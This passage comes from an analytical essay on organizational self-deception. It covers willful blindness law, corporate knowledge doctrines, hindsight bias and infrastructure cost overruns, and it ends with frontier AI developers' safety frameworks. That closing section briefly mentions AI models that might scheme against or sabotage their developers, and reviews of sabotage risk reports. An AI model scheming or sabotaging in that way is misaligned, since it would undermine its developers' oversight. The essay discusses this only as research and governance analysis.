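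The reaction to Rajan is weak evidence of self-deception, though it looks foolish now. Summers gave a reason for disagreeing, Rajan's figures were open to dispute, and he hadn't predicted a fall in house prices. Many people in the room had helped shape or defend the system he was criticizing, which gave them a motive to dismiss him. Greenspan at least seems to have been sincere. He told Congress in October 2008 that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders.

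### Later evidence

Later research has supported both explanations. In 2015, Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin published evidence that sellers had misdescribed about one in ten of the securitized loans they studied, for example by hiding a second mortgage on the same house. In 2021, John Griffin reviewed a decade of such research and concluded that conflicts of interest and false reporting had been widespread among the firms that made and rated these securities.

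Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong studied 20 countries between 1920 and 2012. They found that after rapid growth in bank lending, bank shares were more likely to crash and earned lower returns on average. Shareholders who had seen the danger would have paid less for the shares and earned higher returns as compensation. Shareholders don't receive bankers' bonuses, so bonuses can't fully explain their optimism.

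Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Adam Guren and Timothy McQuade looked back at the housing boom from 2020. By then house prices had recovered, and the cities with the biggest booms had gained the most over the whole cycle. Buyers had been right that these cities were becoming more valuable, but they had expected too much too soon. The optimism of 2005 was therefore less absurd than it seemed in 2009, and an honest mistake explains much of it better than self-deception does.

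Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a clearer case of a bank protecting a comforting figure. Its models had repeatedly shown that rising interest rates could cost it more than its own limits allowed. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank changed an assumption in April 2022 about how long customers would leave their deposits. The change removed the breach from its reports without reducing the risk. The bank did have a study of its depositors to support the change. Managers were deceiving themselves if they sought the study to get a lower figure and then believed the result, but they were deceiving the Federal Reserve if they used it only to satisfy their supervisors.

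## When does the law treat avoiding knowledge as knowing?

An accountant told Congress that Joseph Cassano had kept him away from AIG's valuations. If so, Cassano was controlling what someone else could find out. People can also avoid finding things out themselves, sometimes for legal reasons. Many crimes require the offender to act "knowingly", so a man who suspects that his suitcase contains drugs may prefer not to open it. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat deliberately avoiding knowledge of a probable fact as knowledge of it.

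### From naval stores to a secret compartment

Lawyers usually cite Regina v. Sleep, an English case from 1861, as the origin of the doctrine of wilful blindness. A jury had convicted Sleep of possessing naval stores that bore the government's mark. The jurors thought he could have found out about the mark, but they had not found that he knew of it or that he had "wilfully shut his eyes to the fact", so the judges quashed his conviction. Wilson, in *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness*, traces the idea back further, to English forgery cases of the early nineteenth century.

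Wilson quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who defended the rule with a remark about self-deception. People readily decide that their suspicions are unworthy of them, he wrote, when it is to their advantage to do so. The rule therefore covered anyone who became suspicious and then deliberately stopped asking because he wished to remain ignorant. A Canadian judge convicted Marabella on this basis in 1956. Marabella had asked where some very cheap copper came from, and the seller told him never to mind, because he could always take it to Hamilton instead. Marabella bought the copper and asked nothing more.

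American courts developed the doctrine largely through drug cases. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed the conviction of a man who had driven into the country with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. He testified that he hadn't known it was there. The trial judge told the jurors that they could still convict him if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Most of the appeals judges agreed, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge and that people ordinarily say they know things they aren't absolutely certain of.

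Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented with three colleagues. He preferred the test in the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's 1962 set of model criminal laws. Under the code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The Jewell jury instruction mentioned neither the high probability nor the exception. Kennedy gave the example of a child in Mexico who gets a gift-wrapped package from his mother and decides to take it home without looking inside, and who is innocent even though he has a conscious purpose not to learn what it contains.

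The exception for actual belief matters more here than it did to Jewell because it covers someone who has succeeded in deceiving himself. Under the code, a driver who had persuaded himself that the compartment was empty would not "know" about the marijuana, no matter how much evidence he had explained away.

### The deep fryer

The US Supreme Court set out its own test in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011). SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one of the fryers there and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying an American retailer.

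Federal law makes a company liable if it induces others to infringe a patent, and the Court held that liability requires knowledge of the infringement. It then held, by eight votes to one, that willful blindness satisfies this requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court did not put a number on "high".

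Pentalpha passed both parts of the test. Its president, John Sham, had studied the market and thought the French fryer worth copying. He held US patents himself and knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no American patent markings, so the bare fryer told him nothing. As for deliberate action, the justices could think of only one reason to keep the lawyer in the dark, which was to be able to deny knowledge later. Different facts would have put Sham in a different legal category:

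| What Sham thinks | What he does | His state of mind in law |
|---|---|---|
| He has read SEB's patent | Sells the copy | Knowledge |
| The fryer is probably patented | Hides from his lawyer that it is a copy, then sells it | Willful blindness |
| There is a substantial risk that it is patented | Sells the copy without checking | Recklessness |
| He never considers the question, though he should | Sells the copy | Negligence |

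Only the first two would make him liable for inducing infringement. The lower court had asked whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices rejected that test as too loose, partly because it required no active effort to stay ignorant, so Marabella's case is harder than it looks. He believed, or ought to have believed, that the copper was stolen, but all he did to avoid finding out was stop asking. Most organizations that avoid unwelcome facts do it the same way.

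The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Supreme Court had never before held that willful blindness could stand in for actual knowledge, and that the test might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Federal prosecutors already relied widely on the doctrine, according to *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022). Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the lone dissenter, 35 years after Jewell. He argued that someone who sees a high probability of infringement might still conclude that there is none, and that such a person does not know there is infringement. The Court's two-part test leaves out the code's exception for actual belief, so it gives less protection than the code to a defendant who sees a high probability of infringement but believes there is none.

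### Knowing and carrying on

The Supreme Court has since limited what knowledge alone can prove, most recently in Cox v. Sony, decided on March 25, 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who pirated music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years and cut off 32 subscribers for infringing. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

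All nine justices voted to reverse. The majority held that a provider is not liable for customers' infringement merely because it knows about it. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), this leaves only two routes to liability: inducing the infringement or selling a service tailored to it. In a separate opinion, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the majority's approach "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026), though she agreed that the facts did not show the necessary intent.

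Cox keeps the definition of willful blindness but limits its legal effect in one area of copyright law, where a provider who would not be liable with full knowledge is not liable for willful blindness either. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, points out that the copyright statute, unlike patent law, has no specific rules on contributory infringement. Global-Tech interpreted those patent rules, so it should still stand. An earlier decision, in June 2025, is consistent with Cox. The Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers because supplying dealers while failing to stop the rogue ones did not amount to helping with their crimes.

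### Adding up what employees know

A company can learn things, or avoid learning them, only through its people, so courts need a rule for attributing knowledge to it. The basic rule in American federal law treats a company as knowing whatever an employee knows within the scope of her job. If one engineer at a car manufacturer learns that a brake is faulty, the manufacturer can't plead ignorance on the grounds that she told nobody.

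The harder case is when no employee knows the whole fact. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known decision on it. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough went to the same branch, handed one teller several checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals at the time. A jury convicted it on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

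The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under this instruction, if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The bank objected that this punished it for poor internal communication. The appeals court replied that corporations divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all the information.

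Under this rule, the board of trustees in the hidden-profile example would "know" all the merits of building A, although it relied on the belief that B was better. The information combined under the judge's instruction is closer to evidence than to belief. Self-deception also requires that a group possess contrary evidence, so the doctrine is a fair test of one of its conditions. But the doctrine counts this evidence as knowledge even though it may never have affected what anyone did.

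The bank's conviction required more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. The jury also had to find that the failure to report was willful, either because some employee willfully failed to file or because of "flagrant organizational indifference". A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff guessed that he was a bookmaker. With evidence like this, the jury hardly needed to combine what different employees knew. Critics have argued that later readers turned a case about ordinary willful blindness into a theory of corporate minds.

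Other courts have refused to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. In 2004, the Fifth Circuit held in a securities fraud case that a company has the required state of mind only if some individual responsible for the false statement had it. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, heard the case of a contractor that had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it had no conflicts of interest. The court threw out a verdict that the contractor had knowingly made false claims, because the jury instructions let jurors find that knowledge by combining what individually innocent employees knew. The judges considered this only a loose way of saying that the company should have known.

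Whether or not a court combines what different employees know, its rule gives some companies a reason to behave badly. If it doesn't, a company does better in court when its departments don't talk to one another. Patent law creates a similar incentive for individuals. A court can triple the damages for deliberate infringement, and lawyers have long advised engineers not to read competitors' patents. But if a court does combine employees' knowledge, every inspection report and email raising a concern could become evidence in a future prosecution, and a cautious company may decide to write fewer of them. The more conscientious company may even be the one that loses, because it had more in its files.

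### Directors who never asked

Delaware, where a large share of American public companies are incorporated, requires directors to seek information about their companies. In the 1996 Caremark case, which arose from illegal payments at a health-care company, Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to it. The state's supreme court adopted the rule in Stone v. Ritter ten years later. Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore the information it provides.

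Shareholders rarely win such cases, and for two decades few got past a motion to dismiss. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for several years. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it, and its minutes showed no discussion of the reports. In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes, because shareholders alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring the planes' safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Neither case went to trial, so no court found that the allegations were true.

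These suits depend on documents that shareholders can demand from the company before they sue. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature limited these mostly to formal records, such as minutes and board papers. That makes it harder for shareholders to get an email in which a director dismisses a problem. They can still get the kind of evidence that mattered in Marchand, where a subject was missing from the minutes.

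Unlike willful blindness, a breach of the duty to monitor does not depend on whether directors suspected anything, since a board that has never heard of a danger can still have failed to set up a way of hearing about it. But liability still depends on what directors knew about their own conduct. The court in Stone v. Ritter held that they must have known they were not doing their duty. Directors who set up a feeble system and sincerely think it adequate have therefore not acted in bad faith, even if they think so because a better one would have been expensive.

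### The man who has convinced himself

Suppose instead that Sham thought the French fryer was probably patented when he bought it. But he badly wanted the American order, and over the next few weeks he told himself that a fryer was too ordinary to patent and that the French had surely not bothered to get a patent in the United States. By the time the first shipment left, he sincerely believed there was no patent. His evidence had not improved, but he no longer believed a patent was highly probable, so he would not meet the first part of the Global-Tech test.

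He may not be reckless either, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. If Alfred Mele is right that self-deceivers still consciously think there is a significant chance they are wrong, then many of them are aware of the risk and could be convicted of offenses that require only recklessness. A man who has removed even that doubt is only negligent. So the more completely a person deceives himself, the less he can be charged with, while someone honest enough with himself to keep suspecting the truth could be convicted of acting knowingly.

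The philosopher Kevin Lynch argued in 2016 that willful blindness is not the same as self-deception. Willfully ignorant people suspect the truth and avoid confirming it, but they need not have persuaded themselves of anything. Richard Holton makes the same distinction. If Lynch is right, a court can't eliminate the difference by stretching the definition.

The gap is narrower in practice, because jurors can't see into Sham's head and must go by what he did. A man who is sure that there's no patent has little reason to mislead his patent lawyer. Kennedy made a similar point in his Global-Tech dissent, arguing that courts don't need willful blindness because a jury can often infer actual knowledge from a defendant's efforts to avoid the evidence. That argument goes too far for self-deceivers, who also avoid evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of bad news may well refuse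 to look, and 20 percent is not a high probability. Rod Ismay opposed an independent review of Horizon because it would cast doubt on past prosecutions. His reason shows that he saw a danger in looking, but not that he thought the software was probably at fault.

The law professor David Luban proposed in 1999 that we look at the earlier moment when a person arranged his own ignorance. He distinguished foxes, who plan to do wrong and want an excuse ready, from ostriches, who can't face what they might find. A fox is at least as bad as someone who knows. An ostrich's blame depends on what she would have done had she looked. Luban's approach works well for the imaginary Sham if he misled his lawyer during the first weeks, while he still thought the fryer was probably patented, because he then had both the belief and the deliberate act before the sale. It doesn't help if his wish for the order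 biased his judgment from the start, so that he never thought a patent likely. Also, a jury could seldom be confident about what an ostrich would have done.

Alexander Sarch defends the doctrine differently in his 2019 book *Criminally Ignorant*. He accepts that willfully ignorant people don't know, and that courts are pretending they do. He thinks the pretense is fair when the defendant is as culpable as someone who acted with knowledge, as some but not all willfully ignorant people are, and that the criminal law could use more fictions of this kind. One could extend the argument to a self-deceiver who distorted the evidence badly enough, but Kennedy's objection is strongest here. If a statute says "knowingly", a defendant can fairly complain when judges convict him for something they consider equally bad, and a legislature that wants to punish careless belief can write a law that says so.

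### Companies that sincerely believe

Mihailis Diamantis has argued that courts deciding what a company knew should stop searching for an employee who knew it. Jurors infer a person's state of mind from a pattern of behavior, and he thinks they could do the same for a corporation by asking what role a piece of information plays in how it operates. This approach would have fit the case of the tobacco directors who set money aside for lawsuits while the company denied that smoking was dangerous. It also answers the complaint that present rules reward structures that keep companies ignorant, since a company could no longer escape liability merely by spreading a fact across several departments.

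It is less clear how such a test would apply to the safety board whose item-by-item votes pass a product that every reviewer thinks unsafe. The objections are in the file, but the company's rules prevent them from influencing anything. If knowledge is information that a company uses, this company doesn't know that its product is dangerous. From advertising to production, it acts as if it believes the product is safe. A jury would have to ask whether managers' wish to launch had shaped the rules. Even if it had, the jury would have found a biased procedure, which is not obviously the same as knowledge.

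Britain has gone further and made large organizations liable for some frauds regardless of what their directors knew. Since September 1, 2025, such an organization commits an offense if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors need not show that any director knew or suspected anything, so the board's ignorance does not protect the company. But they must still prove the underlying fraud, which requires dishonesty. If the salesman, his manager and the board have all sincerely persuaded themselves that a worthless product works, nobody has been dishonest and the company has not committed the offense.

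## How can an outsider tell self-deception from lying or honest error?

Historians, journalists and regulators who accuse an organization of deceiving itself mostly work from documents, whereas jurors can watch a defendant answer questions. They also tend to start after a disaster, when the warnings that came true are easy to find and hard to imagine doubting.

### Knowing how it ended

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once we know it happened. He gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had not heard how the war ended gave a British victory about one chance in three. Those he told that the British had won read the same account but put the chance at more than half. Groups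 he told of a different ending also raised the odds of the ending they had heard.

Asking people to answer as if they did not know an event's outcome barely reduced its influence on their judgments. They also judged details that fitted the outcome they had been told to be more relevant. This makes accusations of self-deception hard to assess, because they depend on how strong the organization's evidence was at the time.

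Hindsight can also distort what witnesses remember knowing. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Later, when people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember having thought it more likely than they actually had. An employee who tells an inquiry that she always knew the product would fail may be sincere but wrong about what she knew, so a memo she wrote beforehand is better evidence.

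An accuser's other beliefs can also distort the charge of self-deception. In *Reality check*, Moore recalls Sissela Bok's point that whom we call self-deceived depends on what we think is beyond dispute. Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French political thinker, was certain that witchcraft was real, so he thought that people who couldn't see it were deceiving themselves. The poet Petrarch had Saint Augustine make the same charge against people who pursued earthly passions instead of contemplating their sins. The charge assumes that the accuser has read the evidence correctly, so it can't serve as proof of that reading.

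### An observer without the wish

Galeotti tries to solve this by replacing the accuser with an impartial observer. On her account, people are self-deceived if they believe something they wish were true and someone with the same evidence but without the wish would have concluded the opposite.

Moore objects that weighing evidence takes more than a lack of emotion. Accepting a claim means deciding how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose two engineers inspect a dam and agree that there is a 5 percent chance it is unsound. One thinks a collapse would be 100 times as bad as draining the reservoir unnecessarily, so she would call the dam safe only if the chance were below about 1 percent. The other thinks a collapse would be only 5 times as bad, since few people live downstream, so he would accept a chance of up to about 17 percent. She reports that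 the dam is unsafe and he reports that it is safe, though neither wants a particular answer.

The example also suggests that asking for a probability instead of a verdict would partly answer the objection. If the second engineer hoped for a contract and reported a 1 percent chance when the inspections supported 5 percent, his wish would have changed how he read the evidence, not just how much risk he accepted. The engineers must still use some judgment in deciding which measurements to trust.

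Galeotti replies that by "dispassionate" she means only that the observer doesn't share the particular wish, and that the observer can have other values. Friends can often tell that a man is deceiving himself about his marriage because they don't share his anxious wish for it to be happy. She concedes that in politics the evidence is often clear only in hindsight, but she thinks it is relatively easy to establish that a belief runs against that evidence.

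Her test survives Moore's objection when used as a diagnosis, but it works much better with real observers than with imagined ones, because people tend to imagine observers who agree with them. For example, the governments that opposed the invasion of Iraq served as real observers on the question of its weapons. Real observers can also mislead, since a rival or campaigner who lacks the wish may have the opposite one.

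Galeotti also wants such observers to prevent self-deception. Just as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens, a government could commit itself in advance to a referee who doesn't depend on the leader or identify with the plan. Moore would rather bring in people with different wishes. He cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people look mainly for arguments that support their own view but are better at judging other people's arguments. Opponents will therefore look for evidence that the group has neglected. Galeotti answers that such studies assume everyone wants the best result, and that frightened advisers may not. For the same reason, she doubts that a devil's advocate inside the group would stay independent.

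Referees and opponents are good at different things. An opponent has a reason to dig for facts that a department would rather not discuss, but he can't settle the question, and a leader can ignore him. Many courts use both opponents and referees, with a partisan lawyer on each side and a judge who works for neither. But Moore admits that crises leave little time for either remedy, and that secrecy limits how many people could check the group's reasoning.

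### Why big projects cost more than planned

Public works allow a better test than wars, because there are many of them and each has a forecast to compare with the final cost. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of 44 urban rail projects that cost an average of 45 percent more than forecast and attracted half the expected passengers.

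They offer two main explanations besides bad luck. Planners may be deluded, concentrating on the details of their own project and neglecting how similar ones turned out. Or they may deceive others, understating costs so that their project gets the money instead of someone else's. Delusion in this sense becomes self-deception if a planner avoids or dismisses the record of similar projects because she wants hers to go ahead. But she can also make the mistake without caring what the answer is, so delusion alone is not quite self-deception.

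To judge which explanation is more likely, they ask whether forecasters gain by being wrong and whether they get enough feedback to learn:

| | Frequent, clear feedback | Rare or slow feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from a false forecast | Weather forecasts: few errors | New businesses: delusion |
| Something to gain from a false forecast | Release dates of computer games: deception | One-off concert halls and stadiums: both |

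Entrepreneurs who own most of their company mainly risk their own money. A third of entrepreneurs are certain that they will succeed, but more than 80 percent of such ventures fail. Even if everyone who succeeded had been certain, about four in ten of those who were certain would still have been wrong.

The Sydney Opera House cost 1,400 percent more than its published budget, which politicians had kept low to get approval before an election. The architect's son said the real budget was eight times the published one. If he was right, the final cost was still nearly double what the builders expected.

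Rail and road projects offer a rough comparison. Rail projects typically compete with one another for government grants, while road money tends to come as a block, so rail promoters gain more by exaggerating. Cost overruns are on average twice as large on rail projects as on road projects. Rail forecasts also overestimate passenger numbers by about 100 percent, while road forecasts show no such bias. A study of 234 projects listed deliberate slanting as a main cause of inaccurate forecasts for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But countries build more roads than railways, so road planners also have more chances to learn, which may explain part of the difference.

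### The projects nobody built

In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues report that 86 percent of the transport projects in their data went over budget and that the average overrun was 28 percent. They argue that if planners were making honest errors, costs should come in below the estimate about as often as above it. They calculate that the chance of such a lopsided pattern arising at random is less than 1 in 1,000.

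This argument overlooks how governments choose projects, as Eliasson and Fosgerau had already shown in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013). Suppose ten proposed roads would each cost $100 million. Engineers estimate five of them at $80 million and five at $120 million, so their errors cancel out. The government builds the five with the lower estimates, and every one of them goes 25 percent over budget, although nobody was optimistic or lied. The other five would have cost less than their estimates, but nobody finds out because they are never built.

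Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated project selection using 461 road and rail investments proposed in Sweden. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the chosen projects went over budget by about 15 percent on average. At 50 percent, the average overrun was about 30 percent, close to the figure in Flyvbjerg's data. They accept that some promoters lie, but show that overruns alone can't prove it.

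Selection also complicates the comparison between rail and road. Competition for grants gives promoters a reason to lie, but it may also give the government a larger field of uncertain estimates to choose from, which would increase overruns even if everyone were honest. The confessions are harder to attribute to selection. One planner told researchers that planners often know the real costs and know that the budget is too low, but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

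The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured against. Two critics of Flyvbjerg's work, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, prefer the budget at the time of the contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the earlier budget on which officials decided to build, because they want to know whether those officials were well informed.

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that Swedish estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between a project's entry into the national plan and the point when it was ready to build, though for half of the projects they rose by 20 percent or less. From the final go-ahead to completion, costs rose by an average of only 4 percent. So Swedish planners could estimate costs well once they had settled on a design. But governments rarely cancelled a project already in the plan, even if its estimate had risen sharply. This reluctance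 to act on bad news doesn't require a false belief about the cost.

Eliasson thinks it may be impossible to tell how much optimism, lying and selection each contribute to overruns. He notes that Flyvbjerg's earlier papers mostly blamed deliberate misrepresentation, while later ones blame optimism. ENR's *Study* describes Oxford research on 86 years of projects that also attributes misleading forecasts to ingrained optimism. Forecasts that stay wrong for decades are therefore compatible with either lying or optimism.

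Whatever the cause, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors recommend a remedy that resembles Galeotti's observer. In reference class forecasting, planners set aside the details of their project and look at what similar ones cost. In 2004, the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated its cost at £255 million and added 25 percent for surprises, for a total of about £319 million. Reviewers compared it with 46 other rail projects and concluded that even a budget of £357 million would have a 50 percent chance of being too low. To cut that chance to 20 percent, the city would need £400 million. A stake in the tram couldn't have affected what the finished projects cost, but it could affect which projects someone chooses to compare. Eliasson also points out that adding the same percentage to every rail project doesn't help a government choose between them.

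### Five signs

An outsider can look for five signs, but they don't all point the same way:

| Sign | Honest error | Lying | Self-deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization held contrary evidence | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Welcome findings faced an easier test than unwelcome ones | Rarely | Perhaps, for show | Yes |
| Someone had a motive for the belief | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| People staked their own money or safety on it | Often | Rarely | Often |
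| Forecasts erred in one direction and stayed wrong after feedback | Rarely | Often | Often |

A good case for self-deception needs evidence against both honest error and lying. The strongest evidence against honest error is that the group held welcome and unwelcome claims to different standards of proof, and the strongest evidence against lying is that its members stood to lose personally if the belief was false.

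Contrary evidence in an organization's files is weak evidence against honest error if its importance became clear only later. It is stronger if someone explained at the time what it meant, and if most similar warnings had not been false alarms. Feynman gathered some of his estimates of shuttle risk from engineers after the Challenger disaster, when hindsight might have made the engineers more pessimistic. The Thiokol engineers' objections are better evidence because they raised them the night before the launch.

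To show that an organization had a double standard, an outsider has to compare how it treated findings of similar quality. Even then, the double standard may be innocent, given Moore's point about the consequences of mistakes. It can be sensible to demand more proof of a warning than of a reassurance if a false alarm would do serious harm and a missed warning would not. That can't excuse the double standard on the Challenger call, because losing a shuttle was far worse than delaying its launch.

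A motive by itself is weak evidence of self-deception, since almost everyone in an organization would like to think it is doing well, including people who turn out to be right. The evidence is stronger if others with the same information but without the motive reached a different conclusion. If they reached the same one, or if the belief is older than the motive, honest error is more likely.

Mortgage managers who bought second homes near the peak of the boom probably believed it would last. But a personal stake is evidence only of what that person believed, and his colleagues may have been lying. It is also weaker evidence if he stood to gain more than he could lose, because he may have gambled knowing the risk.

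Before treating one-sided forecasts as a sign of self-deception, an outsider has to rule out selection, where the forecasts look one-sided because they influenced which projects went ahead. This is easiest for things that happen whatever the forecast, such as next year's tax revenue. The outsider also has to check that the forecasters learned how their earlier forecasts turned out. Large projects commonly take 10 to 15 years from planning to opening, and an executive may oversee only one in a career, so many forecasters have never had this feedback. Forecasters who had it and kept a more accurate figure to themselves were lying.

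Different people in the same organization may show different signs. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed a planner who had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost forecasts to satisfy a local politician seeking a federal grant. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, when the project disappointed, the politician told reporters that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake. The planner knew the published figures were false. The politician may have known it too, or may have rejected every unwelcome forecast and sincerely believed the one that remained. If the politician did believe it, the local government was deceiving itself, because it held the accurate figures and its leader's wish for the grant kept it from using them.

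## Are frontier AI developers deceiving themselves about their own risks?

The planner who raised the passenger forecasts worked for the government that wanted the grant. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a similar position because each estimates how dangerous its own products are before deciding whether to use and sell them. An outsider can look for the same five signs in their documents. But the documents cover only a few years, and many of the dangers they describe have not happened, so there are few outcomes to compare the estimates with.

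### How developers judge their own models

Each developer publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and promise extra safeguards if it could. It reports the results in a system card released with the model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company keeps models in closed test environments during research, tests whether they behave as intended when its own staff start using them, and adds protection against misuse when customers do. Outside experts sometimes help, but companies still do much of the testing themselves, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

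The people who make the final safety decisions at frontier AI developers usually also run the business. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that reviewed its decisions, but later referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

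Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. These are some of the weakest areas:

| What a framework should include | Scores of the twelve developers |
|---|---|
| A clear limit on acceptable risk | All below 25% |
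| A commitment to look for unknown risks | Nine scored 0% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Eight scored 0%, Anthropic 75% |
| Internal audits | Seven scored 0% |
| A culture of attention to risk | Eight scored 10% or less, Nvidia 75% |
| Freedom for outside testers to report without interference | All scored 0% |

These scores measure written promises, and a company's practice may be better or worse. The field is also young. But a developer that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent, so most developers could promise more than they do. Vague promises make it hard for anyone, including a company's own staff, to notice when the company has broken one, though vagueness is not itself self-deception.

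### The argument from earlier disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that four conditions behind past disasters are present in AI companies. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, pushes developers to release models quickly, so people who urge caution have to prove their case. Each release that causes no catastrophe makes the next one seem safer. Safety researchers, product teams and leaders work separately, so a concern may not reach the person who decides. The companies define, run and enforce most of the tests, because few outsiders have the expertise. Barkett and colleagues think a developer could follow every safety procedure and still drift toward disaster, much as deviance became normal at NASA through the agency's own reviews.

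Kroll and colleagues draw similar lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl. They describe AI companies in which safety reviewers can't veto a release and research on harms goes through the legal and public relations departments, and note that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". But they reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and think that talk of hypothetical future systems draws attention away from how existing ones do harm. Barkett and colleagues largely agree with them about what is wrong with the organizations, but the overlooked danger they worry about is models that scheme against their developers.

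Both arguments rest on analogy. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence fits drift but also fits companies learning under difficult conditions. All three of their cases were accidents, so the comparison leaves out organizations that faced similar pressures without one. An O-ring is also easier to inspect than a language model, and AI companies talk about their own dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness won't help if the pressures stay the same, but concede that this is hard to verify.

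### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. When Anthropic removed this commitment, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, a change looks like drift if it responds to competition and not to new safety information.

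Anthropic's announcement that it won't stop alone is a poor example of self-deception, because the company explained its reasoning at length in public. A company can tell outsiders which risk it has chosen to take without holding any false belief about how safe its models are.

Stelling and colleagues found less explanation for changes at two other developers. The company then called xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework. Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, but it removed the number and the dates in the next version of its framework. It may have had a good reason, such as the difficulty of measuring the pace. But without a number, it is much harder for a company to discover that it has crossed the threshold.

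Google DeepMind also began to allow comparisons with competitors' models to justify a release. If developers take turns releasing models and each accepts up to 10 percent more risk than the riskiest model already on sale, the risk after ten releases could be 2.6 times as high as at the start, though each company could truthfully say that it had added little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed limits would put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others ignored them. Both points are reasonable, but together they allow risk to rise in a way that no single company's beliefs explain.

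### Just under two

Anthropic has published several assessments of its own risks, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed them with access to confidential material. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative. Two other METR reviews, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), cover the danger that AI will speed up research faster than people can safely manage.

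| What Anthropic assessed | Its rating of the risk | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, summer 2025 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
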